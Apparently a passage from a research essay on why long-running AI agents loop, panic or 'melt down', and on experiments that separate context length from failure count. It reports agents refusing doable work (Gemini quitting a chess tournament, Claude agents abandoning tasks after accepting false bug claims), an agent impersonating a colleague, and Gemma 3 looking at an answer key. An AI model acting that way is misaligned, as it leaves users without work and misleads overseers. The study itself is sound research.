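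The harness regularly summarizes the context, which shortens it but can preserve false information. The repetition should therefore have eased after each summary if length caused it, and continued if a false statement in the summary did. *Gemini 2.5* doesn't report which happened, and it gives no count of repeated actions at different context lengths.

The harness makes the agent's loops even harder to interpret. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and criticized the agent's play. This critic was supposed to catch false beliefs, but, according to the appendix, it also contributed to some of the agent's fixations. A loop could therefore start or stop because of the critic's advice.

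"Agent panic" is easier to link to events in the game. When the model's Pokémon were low on health or on the points they need to use their moves, its reasoning kept returning to the need to heal them or escape. At the same time, its play got worse, and for stretches of the game it stopped using its route-finding tool entirely. This happened often enough for viewers of the live stream to notice.

The Pokémon's health goes up and down throughout the game, whereas failures and steps only accumulate. If panic came and went with health, a long context alone can't explain it. But Google's report gives no counts, and viewers are more likely to remember a dramatic episode than a quiet one. Some of the behavior was also reasonable, since a player should try to heal injured Pokémon, so the neglected tool is a better sign that something had gone wrong.

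Failure didn't always make the agent panic or loop. At one point a quirk of the harness trapped it on a road where the slope pushes the player south. It tried walking out, using an item that normally lets the player escape, and using a digging move. After four hours of failed attempts, it came up with a new idea and had one of its Pokémon fly it to a town.

The agent also finished the game twice, in 813 hours during development and in 406.5 hours with the final harness. Its loops and panics were therefore temporary and don't count as meltdowns.

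### Agents that run for months

The longest public record of a malfunctioning agent comes from the AI Village, a project in which models from several companies each control a computer and pursue shared goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of these models, has repeatedly treated its environment as broken or hostile.

AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* dates an early episode to day 99, when Gemini's terminal, browser and email all seemed to stop working. The email problem is timestamped 18:08, and seven minutes later Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". The editors explain that most of the supposed bugs were Gemini's own misclicks, although its terminal did have a real fault at one point.

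*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes other cases, though Kozobarich and Horwitz, independent observers of the Village, call their account far from rigorous. On the last day of a chess tournament, Gemini asked the staff to fix what it called game-breaking bugs. When they told it to do its best with workarounds, it accused them of not taking it seriously and quit. Another time it fell into despair after failing to stop itself from posting the same message repeatedly. All of these episodes followed a setback, but this is weak evidence that setbacks cause meltdowns, because an agent that misclicks constantly will have had a recent setback whenever it breaks down.

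Waiting also produced loops. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a summary written by another model, says that the agent posted hundreds of nearly identical "I will wait" messages when something blocked it. In some of them, it correctly stated that it was in a loop.

By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had claimed for weeks that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that in the previous week it had documented 58 supposed attacks instead of playing its assigned text adventure. On June 22, the staff asked the other agents to help. They persuaded Gemini to run two simple network tests. Both succeeded, and Gemini withdrew the sabotage claim.

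*Saving Gemini*, the AI Village staff's account, reports that the recovery took nine minutes. During that time, about fifteen agents were sending messages and the tests were returning results, so the intervention mostly added text to the context. As in the vending machine run, new evidence ended the problem without anyone having to clear the context.

The false belief had also outlasted any single context. Gemini had run for more than 1,427 hours, far more than one context window could hold, and it carried its conclusions forward in its memory notes. An agent can therefore begin the day with a short context and still be in the middle of a breakdown, because its notes restore the false belief. The notes also preserved the correction, which was still there a week later. However, AI Digest later reported that the retraction didn't last long. Gemini now blamed bugs instead of an adversary, and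 the staff found that it was no better at its tasks.

Kozobarich and Horwitz also saw the belief spread. Claude models in the Village received Gemini's claims about bugs through the shared chat, came to accept them, and stopped attempting tasks they could have done. The length of each agent's context doesn't easily explain this, though Kozobarich and Horwitz don't compare agents that read the claims with agents that didn't.

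An AI agent running a radio station became repetitive without any reported failure. In Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), a Gemini agent chose songs and talked between them around the clock. Its broadcasts were warm and natural when it started on December 10. A week later, the company switched it from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash, and business jargon began to appear. The agent first said "Stay in the manifest" on January 6. It was saying the phrase 80 times a day by January 10 and 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes, by January 14. By February, roughly 99% of its commentary followed one template.

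The phrase appeared almost three weeks after the change of model and then spread within days. A station that broadcasts continuously would presumably have filled its context, or had its harness shorten it, long before January 6. If so, the spread looks more like a model copying its own recent output than an effect of a growing context. No rejection or error message seems to have triggered it. Andon Labs doesn't describe how the harness managed the history, so this is an inference.

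Distress also appears when the model keeps failing within a single answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on distress after task failure and on "answer thrashing", in which the model repeatedly tries and fails to write the answer it intends. According to a secondary account on monkfrom.earth, thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts. In its example, the model tries to write 810 but keeps writing a different number, with growing exasperation. The account also reports that internal signals associated with desperation and frustration rose during repeated failure. These signals are more direct evidence of a link between failure and distress than the wording of a transcript, but the account doesn't report how long the contexts were.

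Google's best-known case remains ambiguous because the August 2025 news report on it, *Google Gemini struggles to write code*, gives neither the number of tokens nor the number of failed fixes. The report quotes Gemini describing a "long and arduous debugging session" and says that Gemini wrote that it had tried everything it could think of. Gemini then began repeating "I am a failure". Google said that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that the company had already released updates to address it.

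## How to separate length from failures

The hazard is the chance that a meltdown begins at the next step. Context length or the number of failures matters if increasing it raises the hazard while the other and the number of steps so far stay the same.

Meltdowns follow context length more closely than failure count if going from 20,000 to 150,000 tokens raises the meltdown hazard more than going from 2 to 20 failures. Both ranges should be typical for agents, since a wide enough range makes any effect look large. A correlation between average dates, like the one in Vending-Bench, doesn't show which effect is larger.

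### Late meltdowns under a constant hazard

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of melting down at each step, half of all runs will have melted down by step 693, because 0.999 to the power of 693 is about 0.5. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step and never compacts its history would have about 1.4 million tokens by then. The typical meltdown would therefore happen late and in a very long context, even though context length had no effect on the risk.

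Serval makes the same point about errors in general, so at each step it measures the hazard, which is the share of runs still free of errors that make their first one. Qwen3-8B's hazard rose late in the record-keeping task, but time, context length and the number of stored records all grew together, so the experiment can't show that length caused the rise.

Combining easy and hard tasks can also hide a rise in hazard as length increases. Suppose half of the runs are on hard tasks, with a constant hazard of 1% per step, and the other half are on easy tasks, with a constant hazard of 0.1%. The overall hazard falls from 0.55% at the start to 0.11% by step 500, although no run has become safer, because almost all the runs on hard tasks have melted down by then.

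*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this problem affects conclusions from METR's time horizons. The philosopher Toby Ord first found that a constant hazard fit METR's data well, and later concluded that the hazard probably declines during a task. Zhao proves that curves of the usual shape can't show a decline, because tasks with constant or even rising hazards can produce the same curve. Running each task several times helps because researchers can then estimate how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves.

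### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a way to check whether a long task is harder than its parts. In their example of four repairs, the expected success rate is the product of the agent's rates on the separate repairs, each measured from a clean checkpoint. The horizon residual Γ compares this with the observed rate of 10%:

P(expected) = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Γ = ln(P(expected) / P(observed)) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41

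The residual is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A residual of 1.41 means that the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its separate repairs would predict. Zero means no gap, and a negative value means that the agent does better in the full run than predicted, perhaps because it can recover from mistakes.

We can also split the residual among the stages. If the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the gap is widest at the third. But the damage may have begun earlier. For example, a bad edit during the first repair may not have mattered until the third.

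The residual would be 1.41 whatever had lowered the agent's success, so it doesn't identify the cause. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing and calculate the residual again. They could either clear the context or repair the files, but not both.

Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark called ChainSWE, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the files were repaired so that the earlier code was correct, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Damaged files are therefore another possible cause of late failures, and neither the number of tokens nor the number of error messages measures them well.

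### A model of the hazard

A regression can estimate the effect of length while holding failures fixed, and the reverse. Each step of each run is one observation, up to and including the step where a meltdown begins. If h is the hazard at that step, the model is

log(h / (1 − h)) = α + β₁L + β₂F + β₃S + β₄C

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and α sets the baseline. The four predictors change during the run:

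- L is the context length in units of 10,000 tokens. β₁ is the effect of 10,000 more tokens when failures, steps and recent compaction stay the same. If β₁ is 0.1, then 100,000 more tokens multiply the odds of a meltdown by e, or about 2.7.
- F is the failure count, and β₂ is the effect of one more failure at the same length and step.
- S is the number of steps so far. β₃ captures whatever changes over a run apart from tokens and failures, such as a habit becoming fixed.
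- C is 1 if the harness has compacted the history within the last ten steps, and 0 otherwise. β₄ is the effect of a recent compaction beyond that of the shorter context, which L already covers. Lost records would show up here.

β₁ and β₂ have different units, so comparing them directly means little. If both are 0.1, going from 20,000 to 150,000 tokens multiplies the odds by 3.7, and going from 2 to 20 failures multiplies them by 6. In that case meltdowns would follow failures more closely.

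*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model of this form to study when agents first make a "claim", an action that ends their run. Its predictors are the model family and the experimental conditions, which stay fixed throughout a run. A study of meltdowns would have to update the token and failure counts at every step.

### Why ordinary runs give poor estimates

Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens per step, fails at every fifth step and never compacts its history. Every five steps then add exactly 10,000 tokens and one failure. If the log-odds of a meltdown rise by 0.1 over those five steps, the regression can't show whether the rise comes from tokens, failures or steps.

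Real runs are less regular, but the effects of length and failures are still hard to separate. If tokens and failures have a correlation of 0.95, researchers need about ten times as many meltdowns as they would with uncorrelated predictors to estimate each effect with the same precision. At 0.99, they need about fifty times as many.

More data won't fix the problem that failures are harder to measure than length. A program can count tokens exactly, but counting failures takes judgment, since a failed test may be a setback or just the expected result of a first attempt. When two predictors rise together, a regression tends to attribute too much of the effect to the one measured with less error, which here is length.

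Difficult tasks also produce both failures and bad outcomes. In the ALFWorld study by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 32 points lower in runs with an error than in runs without one, but inserting failures lowered it by at most 9 points. The natural runs may have contained more failures than the runs with inserted ones, but task difficulty probably caused much of the gap.

Meltdowns can also lengthen runs. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) uses "meltdown" to mean misbehavior after errors, graded by severity. It found that runs with meltdowns were longer than other runs with errors. Total length includes everything the agent did after the meltdown began, so it can't show whether the length came first. The regression should use the tokens and failures recorded before the meltdown began.

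### Crossing length with failures

An experiment can create combinations of length and failure count that ordinary runs rarely produce. Researchers could pause a coding agent at step 40 and write four 40-turn histories that all lead to the same files. Two would contain 2 failures and two would contain 20. The extra failures would be commands that change nothing, and the histories with few failures would have harmless successful commands of the same length in their place. For each failure count, one history would have 20,000 tokens and the other 150,000, with neutral text inside the tool results making up the difference. Since all four histories have the same number of turns, the number of steps couldn't explain any difference in how the agent behaves afterward.

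The agent would continue from each history for 50 steps without compaction. New results would have to be short to keep the short context from soon becoming long. At 500 tokens per step, that context would grow from 20,000 to only 45,000 tokens.

The table gives invented meltdown rates to show the pattern that each explanation predicts.

| What drives meltdowns | Short, 2 failures | Short, 20 failures | Long, 2 failures | Long, 20 failures |
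|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Failures | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Failures, but only in long contexts | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Length and failures, each separately | 2% | 10% | 10% | 38% |
| Failures, weakened by dilution | 2% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Steps | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In ordinary runs, short contexts usually contain few failures and long contexts contain many. The top three explanations agree on the rates in each of those cells, so only the two middle columns can tell them apart. Neutral text draws attention away from old failures as well as from the instructions, so a longer context might even protect an agent that has failed a lot (see the row on dilution).

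To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 10%, researchers would need about 140 continuations in each of the two cells they compare. To detect a difference between 2% and 4%, they would need about 1,100 per cell.

No published study seems to have run this experiment on agents and recorded when meltdowns began. Wang and colleagues came closest by inserting failures and neutral turns, but they added at most three turns and measured task success. In LOCA-bench, Zeng and colleagues varied length over a much wider range but did not control failures. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into histories, but the histories were probably all short.

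### Neutral text and realistic failures

The agent must be able to safely ignore the added text. In one of Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-8B had to calculate a chain of values from two lists of numbers in the prompt. It got the first 24 values right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48.

A later experiment separated the length of the lists from the number of values requested. With the request held at 24 values, doubling the lists added only 144 tokens but lowered success by 11.5 points. It also led the model to write 1.42 times as much. The model had to find its place in those lists, so the result doesn't show that 144 tokens of neutral text would do the same harm. An experiment on meltdowns should therefore try several kinds of filler, such as blank lines, essays and old build logs. If only the logs cause meltdowns, their content is a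 more likely cause than their length.

*Feedback That Backfires* finds that the wording of a failed call, rather than the error message after it, leads small models to repeat the call. Even a warning that names the call makes repetition slightly more likely. An edited history with 20 copies of one failed command therefore measures the effect of copying as well as the effect of failure. A history with 20 copies of one successful command would show how much copying contributes. Using 20 different failures from the agent's own earlier runs would be more realistic.

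### Using compaction as a natural experiment

Compaction breaks the usual link between length and failures. Suppose a harness cuts the context from 150,000 tokens to 20,000 after the agent has met 12 failures. The failure and step counts stay the same. If only length matters and β₁ is 0.1, the odds of a meltdown should fall to about 27% of their earlier value, then climb again as the context refills. If only the failure count matters, the odds should not change.

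The summary complicates this test because it changes more than length. If it omits the failures, a drop in meltdowns could come from their absence. If it omits successful calls, repetition may increase for the reason that Chen and colleagues demonstrated by deleting the record of a call. Researchers can check both by continuing from the same point with different versions of the history:

| What the model receives | Tokens | Failures listed | Successful calls listed |
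|---|---|---|---|
| Original history | 150,000 | 12 | all |
| Complete summary | 20,000 | 12 | all |
| Complete summary with neutral text | 150,000 | 12 | all |
| Summary without failures | 20,000 | 0 | all |
| Summary without successful calls | 20,000 | 12 | none |

The complete summary contains the same information with and without the neutral text, so any difference in the agent's behavior between the two must come from the added text. Leaving out the failures tests their effect at a fixed length, and leaving out the successful calls tests the effect of lost records. The summary without failures should still state what the agent learned from them, such as that a package is not installed, because otherwise the agent may reasonably retry something that has already failed.

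Min and colleagues have shown that it is practical to restore an agent's environment and continue from it with different histories. Their continuations lasted at most five actions, long enough to see a repeated call but too short to see a lasting breakdown.

The timing of compaction is another confound. Harnesses usually compact when the context is full, which happens more often in long and troubled runs. Peng and colleagues cite a software benchmark in which none of the 71 runs with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may have caused those failures, or the runs may already have been failing. Choosing the compaction step at random in advance would remove this confound.

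The random steps should also cover the whole run. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compacted histories 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through tasks. Average performance on search tasks was 52.9% with compaction at the 25% point and 34.6% at the 75% point, while on coding tasks it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. An experiment that always compacted late could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the two kinds of task.

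### Runs that end early

Many runs stop before a meltdown can occur, which statisticians call censoring. If a run reaches its limit at step 300 without a meltdown, the analysis should count those 300 steps as meltdown-free and assume nothing about later steps. Censoring causes no bias as long as the reason for stopping is unrelated to the risk of a meltdown, as with a fixed limit on steps.

A loop detector violates that condition because it stops runs as they start to go wrong. Suppose agents take 1,000 steps in long contexts, with 2 recorded meltdowns and 8 runs stopped by the detector. Treating those 8 as ordinary censoring gives a hazard of 0.2% per step, while counting them as meltdowns gives 1%. The true figure is probably in between, since some agents would have recovered. The best solution is to let the detector record the loop without stopping the run.

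No statistical method can recover the hazard beyond a token limit. Runs also end when their tasks are completed, so those that reach long contexts tend to involve harder tasks. Comparing continuations from the same saved state avoids this selection bias.

### When did the meltdown begin?

The answer also depends on which event counts as the onset. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), Claude traced the errors in 95 failed runs. The original fault typically came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a run of 200 steps at 2,000 tokens each, that gap would be 268,000 tokens. Researchers who date the onset by the symptom might therefore blame length, even if the faults in the same runs occurred in short contexts.

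One of their examples is an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The onset could be the renaming or one of the first few waiting messages. There might have been no error messages by either point, so a failure count based on them would miss what went wrong.

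Rules based on repetition also have problems. Under Yu and colleagues' rule, an agent that alternates between two actions can have two loop onsets. They found repeated steps in 159 of 334 runs, and 24 of those runs still succeeded, which is another reason to count only repetition that lasts.

When an agent's output sounds distressed, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) recommends checking whether several measures agree and whether the apparent state predicts behavior elsewhere. Rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers raised its frustration on several measures and made it 38 percentage points more likely to look at an answer key. A change in behavior like this would be a stronger sign that a meltdown has started than a few despairing words.

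Researchers should choose several onset rules, such as the first repeat and the tenth, before looking at the results, and check whether length has an effect in the same direction under all of them. If longer contexts make the tenth repeat happen earlier but not the first, length may make it harder for agents to escape loops without making them more likely to enter one.
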